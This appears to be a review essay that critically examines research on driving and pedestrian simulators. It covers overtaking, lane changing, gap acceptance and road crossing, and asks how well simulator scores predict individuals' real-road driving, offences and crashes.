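Speed comparisons are weak evidence about dangerous maneuvers, in which drivers also have to judge what others will do. *Passing Behavior on Two-Lane Roads in a Real and in a Simulated Environment* (Llorca and Farah, 2016) compared overtaking on ten stretches of rural road in Spain with overtaking in a simulator in Israel. On the road, researchers filmed some maneuvers from a platform 11 meters high and recorded others from an instrumented car or truck that they drove for people to overtake. Passing times didn't differ between the two methods, which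 suggests that the instrumented vehicles didn't change how people overtook.

The simulator data came from an earlier experiment by Farah and Toledo (2010). They asked 100 volunteers, recruited through a university, to drive as they normally would in a fixed-base simulator with a picture 60 degrees wide. The volunteers got no instructions about whether or when to overtake. Altogether, the comparison covers 781 completed maneuvers on the road and 487 in the simulator. The averages for overtaking a car were:

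| Measure | Road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the oncoming lane (seconds) | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Distance in the oncoming lane (meters) | 171.5 | 172.8 |
| Speed of the overtaken car (km/h) | 66.7 | 61.4 |
| Speed difference between the two cars (km/h) | 20.6 | 33.3 |
| Distance to the other car before overtaking (meters) | 9.8 | 14.3 |
| Distance to the other car after overtaking (meters) | 23.7 | 36.5 |
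| Safety margin (seconds) | 9.4 | 3.4 |

The time and distance spent in the oncoming lane match well, but largely because two errors offset each other. Drivers in the simulator overtook at a higher relative speed, which shortens the maneuver, but they also left more room before and after it, which lengthens it. Comparing only passing times would miss both errors. The relative speed was higher partly because the experiment used slower cars ahead in the simulator. Adding the speed of the overtaken car to the speed difference gives an overtaking speed of about 87 km/h on the road and 95 km/h in the simulator. So drivers went about 7 km/h faster in the simulator, and the slower cars ahead account for the other 5 km/h or so of the difference in relative speed.

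Llorca and Farah report that the safety margin was nearly three times as long on the road as in the simulator. The critical gap, which drivers were as likely to accept as to reject, was also shorter in the simulator. They had predicted both results, mainly because a simulator crash can't injure anyone.

This explanation is plausible, but the average margins make the evidence for it look stronger than it is, because the two groups of drivers were not offered the same gaps. In the simulator, gaps in oncoming traffic ranged from 5 to 25 seconds in heavy traffic and from 9 to 31 seconds in light traffic. Real roads sometimes have much longer gaps, and the longest safety margin on the real road was 40 seconds, compared with about 21 in the simulator. For example, a driver who needs 7 seconds to overtake might accept any gap of 12 seconds or more. If half of the accepted gaps last 12 seconds and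 half last 40, the average margin is 19 seconds. If the longer gaps last only 20 seconds, the average margin is 9 seconds, even though the driver is just as cautious.

Llorca and Farah partly address this problem by separately analyzing maneuvers with margins under 10 seconds, which they call forced. Margins for these maneuvers were still shorter in the simulator, while longer margins did not differ significantly. They argue that drivers who face no real danger feel less pressure to return to their lane when another car approaches, which is consistent with the results. But a shortage of long gaps could also produce more very short margins within the forced group, so the split does not fully separate drivers' choices from the traffic they encountered.

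The comparison of accepted and rejected gaps is fairer, because the researchers discarded road gaps outside the simulator's range and cases where the driver could not see the next oncoming vehicle. The accepted gaps then did not differ significantly between the two settings (p = 0.08), although short ones were more common in the simulator. The rejected gaps did differ. Llorca and Farah calculate the critical gap from the point where the distributions of accepted and rejected gaps cross, so it depends on which gaps drivers had the chance to reject as well as which ones they accepted. This weakens the lower critical gap as evidence of greater risk-taking.

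The simulator drivers were also younger, at 33 years old on average compared with an estimated 41 on the road, and younger drivers may accept shorter gaps. Drivers in Spain and Israel may also overtake differently, even though Llorca and Farah point out that the two countries have similar speed limits, enforcement and road deaths per inhabitant. The simulator drivers had also spent longer behind the car ahead, 82 seconds on average compared with 62. Hamed and colleagues (1997), cited in Abdel-Aty and colleagues' literature review, found that drivers at junctions in Jordan accept shorter gaps the longer they wait. If the same is true of overtaking, impatience may explain some of the apparent risk-taking.

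Simulator drivers may also have seen the danger less clearly. Llorca and Farah mention that limited screen resolution may make oncoming vehicles harder to detect. A driver who overestimates the distance to an approaching car will leave a short margin without meaning to take a risk. Simulator drivers left more room between themselves and the overtaken car than drivers on the road did, which fits poorly with the idea that they were simply more reckless.

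The data for trucks raise a separate problem, which Llorca and Farah do not discuss. On the road, the speed difference was larger when people overtook a truck than when they overtook a car (24.3 against 20.6 km/h), but in the simulator it was smaller (28.1 against 33.3 km/h). The safety margin fell from 9.4 seconds for cars to 7.6 for trucks on the road, but rose from 3.4 to 4.0 in the simulator. The small rise in the simulator's safety margin could be due to chance, but the reversal in speed difference is probably too large for that, judging by how much the measurements vary.

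Overtaking a truck took longer than overtaking a car in both settings, but the difference was 2.2 seconds on the road and only 0.6 seconds in the simulator. The speed of the overtaken vehicle is unlikely to be the reason, because trucks and cars were about equally fast within each setting. The trucks on the road may have been longer than those in the simulator, or people may have overtaken them in different places. On two other measures of overtaking, the order of cars and trucks in the simulator was the reverse of that on the road, which does not fit the common summary.

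To isolate the effect of danger, researchers would need to give similar people the same gaps in the simulator and in real traffic. This is easier in experiments on crossing a road or turning across traffic.

### Changing lanes

In *Validation of lane-changing behaviour in a weaving section using a driving simulator experiment*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that simulator drivers mostly accepted larger gaps than drivers in real traffic when changing lanes. This suggests that the absence of danger does not generally make simulator drivers accept smaller gaps. The researchers studied a weaving section, a stretch of expressway where an exit ramp closely follows an entrance ramp, so that vehicles joining and leaving have to cross each other's paths. They used three drones to film one in Changsha, China, for 25 minutes, and obtained the paths of 1,669 vehicles. They then rebuilt it in a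 fixed-base simulator in Turin, where 26 Italian and 16 Chinese participants drove it.

| Average | Traffic in Changsha | Italians in simulator | Chinese in simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 55.9 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Gap to the vehicle ahead in the new lane (seconds) | 3.4 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Gap to the vehicle behind in the new lane (seconds) | 1.4 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

A few very long gaps, some over 100 seconds, inflate the averages, but for most types of lane change the whole distribution of gaps also differed between the simulator and the road. The clearest exception was the gap to the vehicle ahead when drivers had to move right to reach their exit, which was similar in both settings. When drivers changed lanes by choice, that gap was much larger in the simulator. Different motives may partly explain this. Drivers on the expressway change lanes to save time, while participants followed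 arrows and had little to gain from an extra lane change, so they could wait for a large gap or stay in their lane.

That does not explain why the gap to the vehicle behind was too large even in lane changes that drivers had to make to reach their exit. Mao and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave a poor rear view, so drivers who couldn't judge the distance behind them left more room. Sometimes drivers failed to notice a vehicle there and forced their way in. The simulated traffic probably also contributed, because the researchers spaced the vehicles 2 to 8 seconds apart, which removed many of the small gaps that drivers used in real traffic in Changsha.

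The simulated traffic could therefore help explain why the errors in the two studies run in opposite directions. Drivers had shorter safety margins in Llorca and Farah's simulator, which lacked the longest gaps found on real roads, and accepted larger gaps in Mao and colleagues' simulator, which lacked the shortest ones. Neither result measures only how much risk people will take when they cannot get hurt.

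Mao and colleagues claim absolute validity for speed and headway (the time between one vehicle and the next), and relative validity for lane-changing measures. The close match in average speed is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers set the speed of the surrounding simulated vehicles from the drone footage, so anyone who kept up with the traffic would have driven at about the right speed. On the ramps, where surrounding vehicles constrain drivers less, people drove faster in the simulator than on the real road.

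The statistical tests were also lenient. Mao and colleagues compared small samples of their measurements and counted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.01, so a p-value of 0.016 for the speed of Italians driving straight through counted as similarity. They used samples because even trivial differences become significant with hundreds of thousands of measurements, but deciding how large a difference matters and testing for that would have been better. Their claim of relative validity is hard to accept for gaps, because drivers on the road left more than twice as much time to the vehicle ahead as to the one behind, while the Italians in the simulator left about the same time to both.

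One strength of the experiment is that it compared two groups of drivers in the same simulator with the same real traffic, which shows how much the choice of participants can matter. The Chinese participants' speeds were statistically similar to those on the road for all four routes through the section, while the Italians drove faster than real traffic when they took the exit ramp. The Chinese participants also came closer to the road data on time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Nationality may not be the reason, because the Chinese participants were also younger and less experienced, and most drove less than 1,000 kilometers a year. Whatever the reason, the gap between the groups makes it harder to dismiss the differences between the Spanish and Israeli drivers in the overtaking study.

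### Crash reports

The Florida researchers also checked whether the simulator identified the more dangerous parts of the intersection. Police had recorded 164 crashes there in four years, including 95 rear-end collisions. Sixteen of the rear-end collisions happened in the northbound right-turn lane of Alafaya Trail, compared with six in the right-turn lanes of Colonial Drive in both directions combined. The researchers suggest that an awkward angle and stopped vehicles make it hard for drivers turning right from Alafaya Trail to see approaching traffic.

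In the simulator, participants followed a car toward the junction, and it braked sharply. Nine of 59 participants hit it in the northbound lane, compared with two of 60 in the westbound lane of Colonial Drive. Participants also followed more closely in the northbound lane, at an average distance of 30 meters, compared with 36 meters in the westbound lane. When participants were the first to turn, 82 percent did not stop fully at the northbound stop line, compared with 58 percent at the westbound one.

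The results for vehicles going straight ahead were also in the expected direction. In the police records, the eastbound approach had the most rear-end crashes and the northbound approach had the fewest. When the simulated light turned yellow 90 meters ahead, 37 percent of drivers on the eastbound approach continued through the intersection, compared with 13 percent on the northbound approach. Running a red light would be a more direct measure of danger, but only four participants did so, too few to compare the approaches.

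This is encouraging evidence that a simulator can rank places by risk, and the participants were well suited to the test. Most of them recognized the intersection, and half of those who did drove through it every day. But the researchers compared only two right-turn lanes and two approaches for traffic going straight, chosen for their contrasting crash records. With only two places in each comparison, a simulator has an even chance of getting the order right by luck. Average braking was harder in the dangerous right-turn lane, but maximum braking was harder in the safer one, by a margin that narrowly missed statistical significance. Crash counts also reflect how many vehicles use a lane, as well as how dangerous it is for each driver.

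The simulator cannot measure how often crashes happen on real roads, because the experimenters made the car ahead brake sharply every time. About 15 percent of participants crashed in the northbound lane, but that is the risk once the car ahead has braked sharply. Predicting the number of real crashes would also require knowing how often drivers in that lane brake that hard with another car close behind, which neither the simulator nor the police reports show.

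## Accepting gaps in traffic: controlled experiments

A controlled experiment can offer people the same gaps in a virtual setting and a physical one, unlike a comparison with ordinary traffic. Pedestrians suit such experiments because they need no vehicle and can show their decision without entering the road. Schneider and Bengler (*Virtually the same?*, 2020) report that about two thirds of the tasks in virtual-reality research on pedestrians involve crossing a street, but that thorough comparisons with real traffic are scarce.

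### The same gaps in three settings

Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, ran the same experiment on a test track, in a projection room and with a virtual-reality headset. A different group of 30 people aged 20 to 35 took part in each setting. The track was a parking lot near Munich with a single lane 4.8 meters wide. Both simulators were in Versailles and showed a virtual copy of the track. In the projection room, large screens formed a corridor and the picture adjusted to the participant's head position.

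Two cars approached at 30 or 50 km/h, with a gap of 1 to 5 seconds between them. Participants saw each combination of speed and gap twice, and stepped forward when they felt they could safely cross between the cars. Nobody actually crossed. With both speeds combined, the percentages of gaps that people accepted were:

| Gap between the cars | Test track | Projection room | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
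| 1 second | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 6.7 | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 seconds | 47.1 | 44.2 | 23.3 |
| 4 seconds | 85.0 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| 5 seconds | 99.2 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| All gaps | 47.5 | 45.0 | 36.0 |

People in the projection room accepted about as many gaps in total as people on the track, but only because they accepted too many short gaps and too few long ones. The total for the headset was lower, which suggests that it makes people too cautious. The critical gap doesn't reveal the projection room's errors either. Linear interpolation between the percentages for 3 and 4 seconds gives a critical gap of about 3.1 seconds on the track, 3.2 in the projection room and 3.7 with the headset.

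Schneider and colleagues also calculated the safety margin each person would have had, based on when they stepped forward and how fast they normally walked. By this calculation, 11 of the crossings people chose on the track (3.8 percent of accepted gaps) would have ended in a collision, compared with 31 in the projection room (11.5 percent) and 6 with the headset (2.8 percent). The projection room therefore produced three times the track's share of dangerous choices, even though its acceptance rate was nearly right. The headset came much closer to the track's share despite having the wrong acceptance rate.

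The projection room had more collisions because people accepted short gaps and started late. On the track, most people stepped forward before the first car had completely passed. In both simulators, people started about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds later than on the track when the gap was 3 seconds long. Half a second is a large part of a 2-second gap, and the few people who accepted such gaps on the track partly compensated by starting early. The projection room had no image on the floor, so a car disappeared while directly in front of the participant, and people may have waited until they could see it again.

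The threefold difference is less certain than the acceptance rates because it is based on a few dozen crossings. Each person made 20 decisions, so a few bold participants could account for much of the difference. Several people also said they would normally walk faster to cross in a short gap, so some of the calculated collisions would not have happened.

The track and the simulators were also in different countries. Schneider and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, and a small follow-up supports them for the headset. According to *Cross-Platform Validation of Pedestrian Simulators*, the final report of the project behind the experiment, 13 people stood on the German track and watched virtual cars added to a live video of their surroundings. They too accepted fewer gaps than the people who faced real cars.

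Participants were poor judges of how realistic their behavior was. Those on the track thought they would take more risks in real traffic, while those in the simulators tended to think they would be more careful. If the groups were alike, they can't both be right, because the track group had already accepted the most gaps. Asking participants whether they behaved naturally therefore can't replace a comparison with reality.

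### The speed of the approaching car

A 4-second gap in traffic is 33 meters long at 30 km/h and 56 meters long at 50 km/h. Pedestrians who judge gaps by distance will therefore accept more 4-second gaps when cars are faster, even though they have no more time to cross.

On the track, people accepted 85 percent of the 4-second gaps at both speeds. In the projection room, acceptance rose from 67 percent at the lower speed to 78 percent at the higher one, and with the headset it rose from 52 to 73 percent. Across all gaps, speed had a statistically significant effect in the projection room (p = 0.020) and with the headset (p = 0.037), but not on the track (p = 0.103).

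The estimated effect on the track had the same direction as in the simulators and was about two thirds as large, with a wide margin of error. The simulators may have exaggerated a real effect or produced a false one, and these p-values can't establish which. Either way, a researcher would have reported that speed changes pedestrians' decisions from the simulator data but not from the track data.

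*Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments* (Feldstein and Dyszak, 2020) provides stronger evidence of a false effect, because the same 30 people took part in both settings. As a car approached, participants stepped back when they thought it was no longer safe to cross. Their decisions on the real road depended on how much time remained before the car reached them, but their decisions with a headset seemed to depend on the car's distance, regardless of its speed.

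Suppose someone wearing the headset always steps back when the car is 25 meters away. The car is then 3 seconds away at 30 km/h but only 1.8 seconds away at 50 km/h. In an experiment on speed limits, pedestrians in this simulator would leave themselves much less time when cars are faster, although the same people on a real road would leave about the same time at both speeds. The simulator would lack relative validity for the effect of speed, which is a more serious fault than a wrong average.

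### Too bold or too cautious

Feldstein and Dyszak's participants were bolder in virtual reality than on a real road. They stepped back when the car was about 2 seconds away in the headset, compared with 2.8 seconds on the road, according to Schneider and colleagues. Schneider and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment, where people wearing a headset turned down gaps that others accepted on the track.

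Schneider and colleagues cite Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues (2018), *The Reality of Virtual Reality*, as another case in which people were less willing to cross in a virtual environment. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which reports no differences between the real and virtual settings for most tasks. *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety* (2020), a later report that describes the same tasks, found no statistically significant difference in people's intention to cross, estimates of distance or perceived risk of crossing, though their estimates of the car's speed did differ. The report recommends virtual reality for evaluating pedestrian safety at vehicle speeds up to 25 mph (40 km/h). These results are weak support for the idea that virtual reality makes people cautious, but the lack of significant differences does not show that the settings were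 equivalent.

The closest match in absolute values comes from *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool for understanding and evaluating pedestrian safety* (2023). Researchers in Virginia built a virtual copy of a real crossing away from any junction. They compared people's behavior there with that of pedestrians in everyday traffic, so the gaps offered in the two settings were not identical. The median accepted gap was 8.05 seconds on the real road and 8.20 seconds in virtual reality. Average walking speeds were also similar, at 5.3 and 5.7 km/h. The probability of crossing rose with gap length at a similar rate in both settings.

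This is good evidence that people can behave normally in a headset, at least in ordinary crossings. Half of the accepted gaps were longer than 8 seconds. At the speed measured on the real road, a pedestrian covers nearly 12 meters in that time, more than enough to cross a typical two-lane street about 7 meters wide. The distributions of accepted gaps also did not differ significantly, but if few people took short gaps in either setting, the comparison could easily have missed a difference in dangerous choices like the one in the projection room.

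The direction of the error therefore differs between studies, and people don't consistently take more risks when a car can't hurt them. Assuming that they do, and adjusting Schneider and colleagues' headset results toward greater caution, would have made those results less accurate.

### Older drivers turning left

A simulator can also be useful for comparing groups of people, even if the gaps they choose in it are too long or too short. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Maneuver Problems of Older Drivers* (1993), by Staplin, Lococo and Sim, compared drivers aged 18 to 55, 56 to 74, and 75 or over. The drivers watched a car come toward them and signaled the last moment at which they could safely turn left across its path. They did this first in a laboratory, where they saw the car on a large video projection, a television monitor and 35 mm film, and then beside a real road, where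 a member of the research team drove toward them at 30 or 60 mph (48 or 97 km/h). Staplin published an article on the left-turn judgments in 1995.

Older drivers wanted significantly larger gaps on all three laboratory displays. On the road, the trend was the same but not statistically significant. Staplin and colleagues stressed that they were interested in relative differences between judgments, not the absolute size of the gaps. Because the trend went in the same direction in the laboratory and on the road, the results support using the simulator for this purpose under the loose definition of relative validity. They do not support it under the strict definition, because the difference between age groups may have been smaller on the road.

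The road test was also less sensitive, since each driver made only two left-turn judgments there. Another part of the study gives some reason to think the laboratory exaggerated the effect of age. When drivers estimated how soon they would be reached by a car that was 5 seconds away, older drivers gave shorter estimates than younger ones on every laboratory display. On the road, the age groups did not differ significantly, but those estimates also came from only a few trials.

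The display affected which age differences appeared. In the left-turn task, younger drivers recognized the oncoming car from further away than older drivers when it was shown on film, but not when it was shown by video projection or on a television monitor. A coarse picture may put everyone at a similar disadvantage and so hide a difference in eyesight. A simulator with such a picture would then seem fair to older drivers while leaving out one of the difficulties they have on the road.

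### Stepping, pressing a button and walking across

The drivers in the left-turn study pressed a brake pedal in the laboratory and a hand-held button on the road. This difference could shift the results even if they judged the traffic identically. When people signal the last safe moment, the car keeps approaching while they respond, so a slower response makes the measured gap smaller. A car at 60 mph covers about 13 meters in half a second. If people take longer to press a pedal than a button, and the researchers do not subtract the extra time, the gaps measured in the laboratory will be too short.

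A delay has a different effect when people step forward to accept a gap. They may still accept the same gaps, but they leave a shorter safety margin, and if they hesitate too long they miss the gap. Schneider and colleagues use this difference to reconcile their results with those of Feldstein and Dyszak. They suggest that people in virtual reality are slower to commit to any decision, which would make them look cautious when they must step forward to cross and bold when they must step back to refuse a gap.

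People in the two simulators started 0.4 to 0.5 seconds later than people on the track, and a similar delay in stepping back would account for about half of the 0.8-second difference that Feldstein and Dyszak found. But it would not explain why their participants relied on distance in one setting and on time in the other.

The difference between the headset and the projection room also reversed between two experiments in the same research project. *Cross-Platform Validation of Pedestrian Simulators* reports that, before the experiment with the track, 90 people in three age groups walked across a virtual two-lane road in the same two types of simulator. They accepted more gaps with the headset than in the projection room, and had more collisions, especially the twelve-year-olds. In the experiment with the track, where participants only stepped forward, they accepted fewer gaps with the headset.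 The difference between walking and stepping may explain the reversal, but the second experiment also had a narrower road, slower cars and no children.

To isolate the effect of the response method, Qi and Menozzi (2023), in *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality*, had the same people use two methods on the same virtual road. They recruited 24 people aged 19 to 30 and got complete crossing-decision data from 20. In one task, participants stood at the edge of the road, stepped forward when they would first cross, and stepped back at the last moment when they still would. In the other, they waited until the last acceptable moment and then walked across in front of the car.

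The critical gap was more than twice as long when people walked across as when they only stepped back. Qi and Menozzi calculated it from the car's position at the last acceptable moment, not from the percentages of gaps that people accepted. Participants also reported more stress when they walked. Stepping back only indicates a person's judgment of the gap, whereas walking requires them to reach the other side before the car arrives, which seems to feel risky even when the car is virtual.

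The room was only 4.1 meters long, so the headset doubled each participant's forward movement to fit a 7-meter street. The car vanished just before it could hit anyone. These artificial features should have made crossing easier or less frightening, so they are unlikely to explain why people wanted more time when they walked. A more serious weakness is that several participants found it unnatural to wait for the last acceptable moment, which pedestrians rarely do in everyday life.

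Qi and Menozzi also compared their stepping results with those of Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018), who had used the same method beside a real road. The critical gaps were similar, which by the usual standard supports the simulator's absolute validity, but only for stepping. If people also want twice as much time when they walk in front of a real car, the critical gaps from both experiments were far too short for actual crossings, and even a perfect match between them would not reveal the error.

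Researchers can't ethically send participants in front of a moving car to check whether people accept the same dangerous gaps on a real road as in a simulator. They can film pedestrians who choose to cross, as the Virginia comparison with everyday crossings required, but then they can't control which gaps people get. No one knows the critical gap for deliberately dangerous crossings on a real road when pedestrians are offered the same gaps as in the simulator.

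## Whether people who take risks in a simulator take them on the road

Most of the comparisons so far are between conditions, such as driving with and without a phone. A bus company screening applicants, or a doctor deciding whether a patient may drive, needs to know whether the people who drive dangerously in a simulator are the same people who do so on the road. A simulator can have relative validity, even by the strict definition, and still be useless for this purpose.

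Suppose five people drive the same street on the road and in a simulator, with and without a phone call, at these speeds in km/h:

| Driver | Road, no call | Road, call | Simulator, no call | Simulator, call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 40 | 51 | 47 |
| B | 47 | 43 | 60 | 56 |
| C | 50 | 46 | 54 | 50 |
| D | 53 | 49 | 48 | 44 |
| E | 56 | 52 | 57 | 53 |
| Average | 50 | 46 | 54 | 50 |

The phone call slows drivers by 4 km/h both in the simulator and on the road, so the simulator measures the call's effect on speed exactly. But the correlation between drivers' speeds in the two settings is zero. An employer who rejected the fastest driver in the simulator would reject B, who is the second slowest on the road. D, the second fastest on the road, would look like the safest of the five.

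An experiment on phone calls subtracts each driver's speed without a call from the same driver's speed with one. This removes whatever makes one driver faster than another, which is what a screening test has to measure, so a simulator could get the effect of a call right and still fail to identify fast drivers. A simulator could also rank drivers correctly by speed but exaggerate the effect of a call, for example if the call slowed them three times as much in the simulator as on the road.

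### Speed in both settings

The most encouraging result comes from *Using driving simulation to predict road speed choice by young male drivers* (Ouimet, Bédard and Bergeron, 2002), which compared the speeds of 19-year-old men at a site on the road with their speeds in a simulator and their answers to a questionnaire about risky driving. The statistics imply a sample of 20. Road speed correlated at 0.66 with average speed in the simulator, 0.68 with speed at the matching simulated site, and 0.44 with the questionnaire answers.

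If speeds are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.68 means that about 74 percent of the men in the faster half in the simulator would also be in the faster half on the road. With a correlation of 0.44, the figure is about 65 percent, and with no correlation it would be 50 percent.

The questionnaire explained 20 percent of the variation in road speed, and adding speed at the simulated site explained another 36 percent. It is less certain that the simulator alone predicts road speed better than the questionnaire alone, because with 20 men the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation with road speed runs from about 0.34 to 0.86 for the simulator and from about 0 to 0.74 for the questionnaire.

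Choosing a speed is behavior in Evans's sense, not performance, so this result counts against his view that simulators can't study behavior. The drivers were all men of the same age, so the correlation can't just reflect young men driving faster than everyone else. But the correlation may not hold for other roads or measures. In the traffic-light experiment near Munich, speeding in the simulator did not predict well who sped on the main road without the app.

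### Simulator scores and road-test errors

In *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, Aksan, Hacker and colleagues (2016) compared groups and individuals in the same experiment. Drivers aged 25 to 50 and drivers aged 66 to 87 completed up to four simulated drives, and 62 of them also drove an instrumented car for about 45 minutes. A driving instructor who did not know their simulator results counted their on-road errors from video.

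| Task | Difference between age groups, simulator and road | Correlation between individual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | Older drivers worse in both | 0.36 |
| Keeping in lane | Older drivers worse in both | 0.37 |
| Controlling speed | Older drivers worse in both | 0.16 |
| Stopping | Not significant in either | 0.13 |
| Turning | Not significant in either | 0.22 |
| Overall | Older drivers worse in both | 0.44 |

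The simulator reproduced the pattern of age differences on every task, but it was much less accurate about differences between individuals. Individuals' simulator and road scores were significantly correlated only for changing lanes, keeping in lane and overall performance. Aksan and colleagues count both kinds of agreement as relative validity, which makes the difference between the two results easy to overlook.

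Even these correlations overstate how well the simulator ranks people of similar age. Because older drivers did worse in both settings, pooling the two groups produces a correlation even if simulator and road scores are unrelated within each group. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that the age difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.14 for speed control, nearly all of the 0.16 that the researchers found. It would produce about 0.19 for changing lanes and 0.10 for keeping in lane. Removing the effect of age still leaves some individual agreement on these two tasks, with correlations of roughly 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. These figures are approximate because the simulator averages include people who did not take the road test.

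In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy (2020) found almost no agreement between individual scores in the simulator and on the road. Thirty experienced drivers each drove a simulator built around a full-size car, a desktop simulator that ran the same software, and a real car. On the road, a professional assessor recorded their faults using the rules of the Irish driving test. The simulated drives included seven tasks, such as following a car, changing lanes and reacting to a pedestrian who stepped into the road.

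Drivers' overall scores in the two simulators had a correlation of 0.63. But the scores' correlation with the number of faults on the road was only 0.05 for the desktop simulator and 0.11 for the full-size one. Eleven drivers made at least one fault dangerous enough to fail them on the driving test. Neither simulator's scores differed significantly between drivers who would have passed and those who would have failed.

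Drivers slowed down and reacted to hazards in similar ways in the desktop and full-size simulators, and Groeger and Murphy claim absolute validity for several measures on that basis. Agreement between two simulators with the same software can't show that either one resembles the road. It would have looked like good evidence of validity, though, if the researchers had compared only the simulators. The desktop version may be an adequate substitute for the full-size one while both fail to identify bad drivers.

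### Learner drivers and the driving test

*Relationships between driving simulator performance and driving test results*, a study included in de Winter's thesis *Advancing simulation-based driver training* (2009), has a much larger sample of 804 learners at 36 Dutch driving schools. They trained in a simulator before their first lesson in a real car and took the driving test about six months later on average. De Winter used the simulator's records to score learners on steering errors, violations such as driving too fast, and how quickly they completed tasks.

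Learners who made fewer steering errors in the simulator were more likely to pass the driving test at the first attempt, but the correlation was weak (−0.19). The correlation for violations was −0.02. With 804 learners, a substantial correlation between simulated violations and test results is very unlikely to have been missed by chance.

An equation that combined the simulator scores with other information, such as age and theory-test results, predicted the outcome correctly for 60.8 percent of learners. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been correct for 54 percent. The simulator scores were better at predicting how long learners took to pass. Those who completed simulated tasks faster and made fewer steering errors tended to pass sooner, with correlations of −0.28 and 0.26.

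People rarely speed on purpose with an examiner beside them, so the driving test mostly measures skill and is a poor guide to how candidates will drive alone. The result for violations therefore does not show that learners who break rules in a simulator obey them on the road. De Winter notes that young men tend to pass more often than young women, although they have a higher crash risk. Findings differ on how well driving tests predict crashes. One review found little association, while another study found a strong one after adjusting for age, mileage and driving in the dark.

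Men and younger learners committed more violations in the simulator, as they do on the road. De Winter takes this as evidence, against Evans, that simulators also measure what drivers choose to do. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a simulator that measured only skill probably wouldn't produce this pattern. But a simulator that reproduces the difference between men and women may still not identify which men break more rules on the road.

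*Relationships Between Years of Licensure and Driving Style*, by De Winter and Kuipers, reports a later simulator test with the same limitation. At a motor show, 650 licensed drivers took the test, which lasted six and a half minutes. Those who had held a license for longer drove more slowly and took fewer risks. This is consistent with crash statistics, but it does not establish that the riskiest drivers in the test were also the riskiest on the road.

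### Offences and crashes

The best evidence for a screening test would be that it predicts later crashes or violations, but many researchers use people's own reports instead. Reimer, D'Ambrosio and colleagues compared drivers' behavior in a simulator with their answers to a written questionnaire and found significant relationships for six measures, including speeding, overtaking and behavior at stop signs (*Using self-reported data to assess the validity of driving simulation data*, 2006).

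These results suggest that simulated driving is related to people's usual driving habits, or at least to their own, possibly inaccurate, view of those habits. But someone who wants to appear careful can do so both in a questionnaire and in a simulator, so agreement between the two may partly reflect how people present themselves to researchers.

Baran, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator*, compared several ways of identifying professional drivers with a history of offences. Twenty-seven Polish truck drivers reported their collisions, accidents, tickets and police radar stops over their whole careers. The researchers used these reports to divide them into 11 drivers with more incidents and 16 with fewer. In the simulator, they measured how much the drivers changed speed in five situations, such as passing a deer or a drunk pedestrian at the roadside.

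Drivers with more incidents varied their speed by 11.5 km/h on average, compared with 17.0 km/h for the others. The difference was statistically significant, but many drivers in the two groups had similar values. The area under the curve, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups, was 0.64. This means that if we picked one driver at random from each group, the one with more incidents would have the riskier score 64 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 0.5, which is within the confidence interval (0.42 to 0.86). A questionnaire about risky driving did slightly better, at 0.70, but its interval also included 0.5.

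The best cutoff for the simulator score correctly flagged 10 of the 11 drivers with more incidents, but it also flagged 8 of the other 16. An employer who used it would have turned away half of the drivers with better records. The cutoff would probably be less accurate for other drivers, because Baran and colleagues chose and tested it on the same 27 people.

Even a simulator score that predicts offences well may predict crashes poorly. Baran and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which offences and crashes had an average correlation of only 0.18. If a simulator score had a correlation of 0.5 with offences and was related to crashes only through them, its correlation with crashes would be 0.5 × 0.18, or 0.09.

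"Crash risk" in a paper's title can refer to crashes in a simulator. In *Crash Risk Predictors in Older Drivers*, the outcome was the number of simulated crashes people had when faced with eight sudden hazards. This measure can identify which abilities help people avoid simulated crashes, but it doesn't show whether the same people crash real cars. *Validation of a computerized driving simulator test of cognitive abilities* explicitly calls for studies of whether its test predicts crash risk. It also warns against using a single test to decide who may drive, because it could misclassify safe and unsafe drivers.

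### Whether poor measurement explains the weak correlations

A low correlation may mean that people behave differently in the simulator, but it may also mean that the researchers measured their driving unreliably. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same people agree. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities.

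Driving tests can be very unreliable. De Winter describes a British study in which 366 learners took the test twice within a few days, with different examiners. Only 64 percent got the same result both times, compared with the 52 percent expected by chance. De Winter derives a reliability of 0.25 from this. Correcting for this unreliability roughly doubles the correlation between steering errors and passing, from −0.23 to −0.47 among the 296 learners who completed the whole simulator course. The Dutch test may be more reliable than the British one, in which case the correction is too large.

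Unreliability could therefore explain much of the weak result for steering errors. It can't explain the result for violations, because doubling −0.02 gives only −0.04. A more likely explanation for that result is that the driving test measures the wrong thing.

Groeger and Murphy's correlations remain weak after the same correction. If their road assessment was as unreliable as the British test, and the correlation of 0.63 between the two simulators is used as the reliability of the simulator scores, the higher of their two correlations would rise from 0.11 to about 0.28. Chance variation in such a small sample is a more serious problem. With 30 drivers, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.11 runs from about −0.26 to 0.45, so their result doesn't rule out the moderate overall correlation that Aksan and colleagues found.

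Restricted samples can also lower correlations, because similar people are hard to rank. If the correlation is 0.5 among all drivers, it falls to about 0.28 in a sample whose simulator scores vary half as much. De Winter suggests this as one reason the learners' correlations were much lower than the 0.6 to 0.8 that Lew and colleagues (2005) found among patients with brain injuries, who differed far more in their ability to drive. But the explanation fits Groeger and Murphy's drivers poorly, since their road performance varied widely, with an average of 22 serious faults and a standard deviation of 15. Ouimet and colleagues found a strong correlation even among men of the same age.

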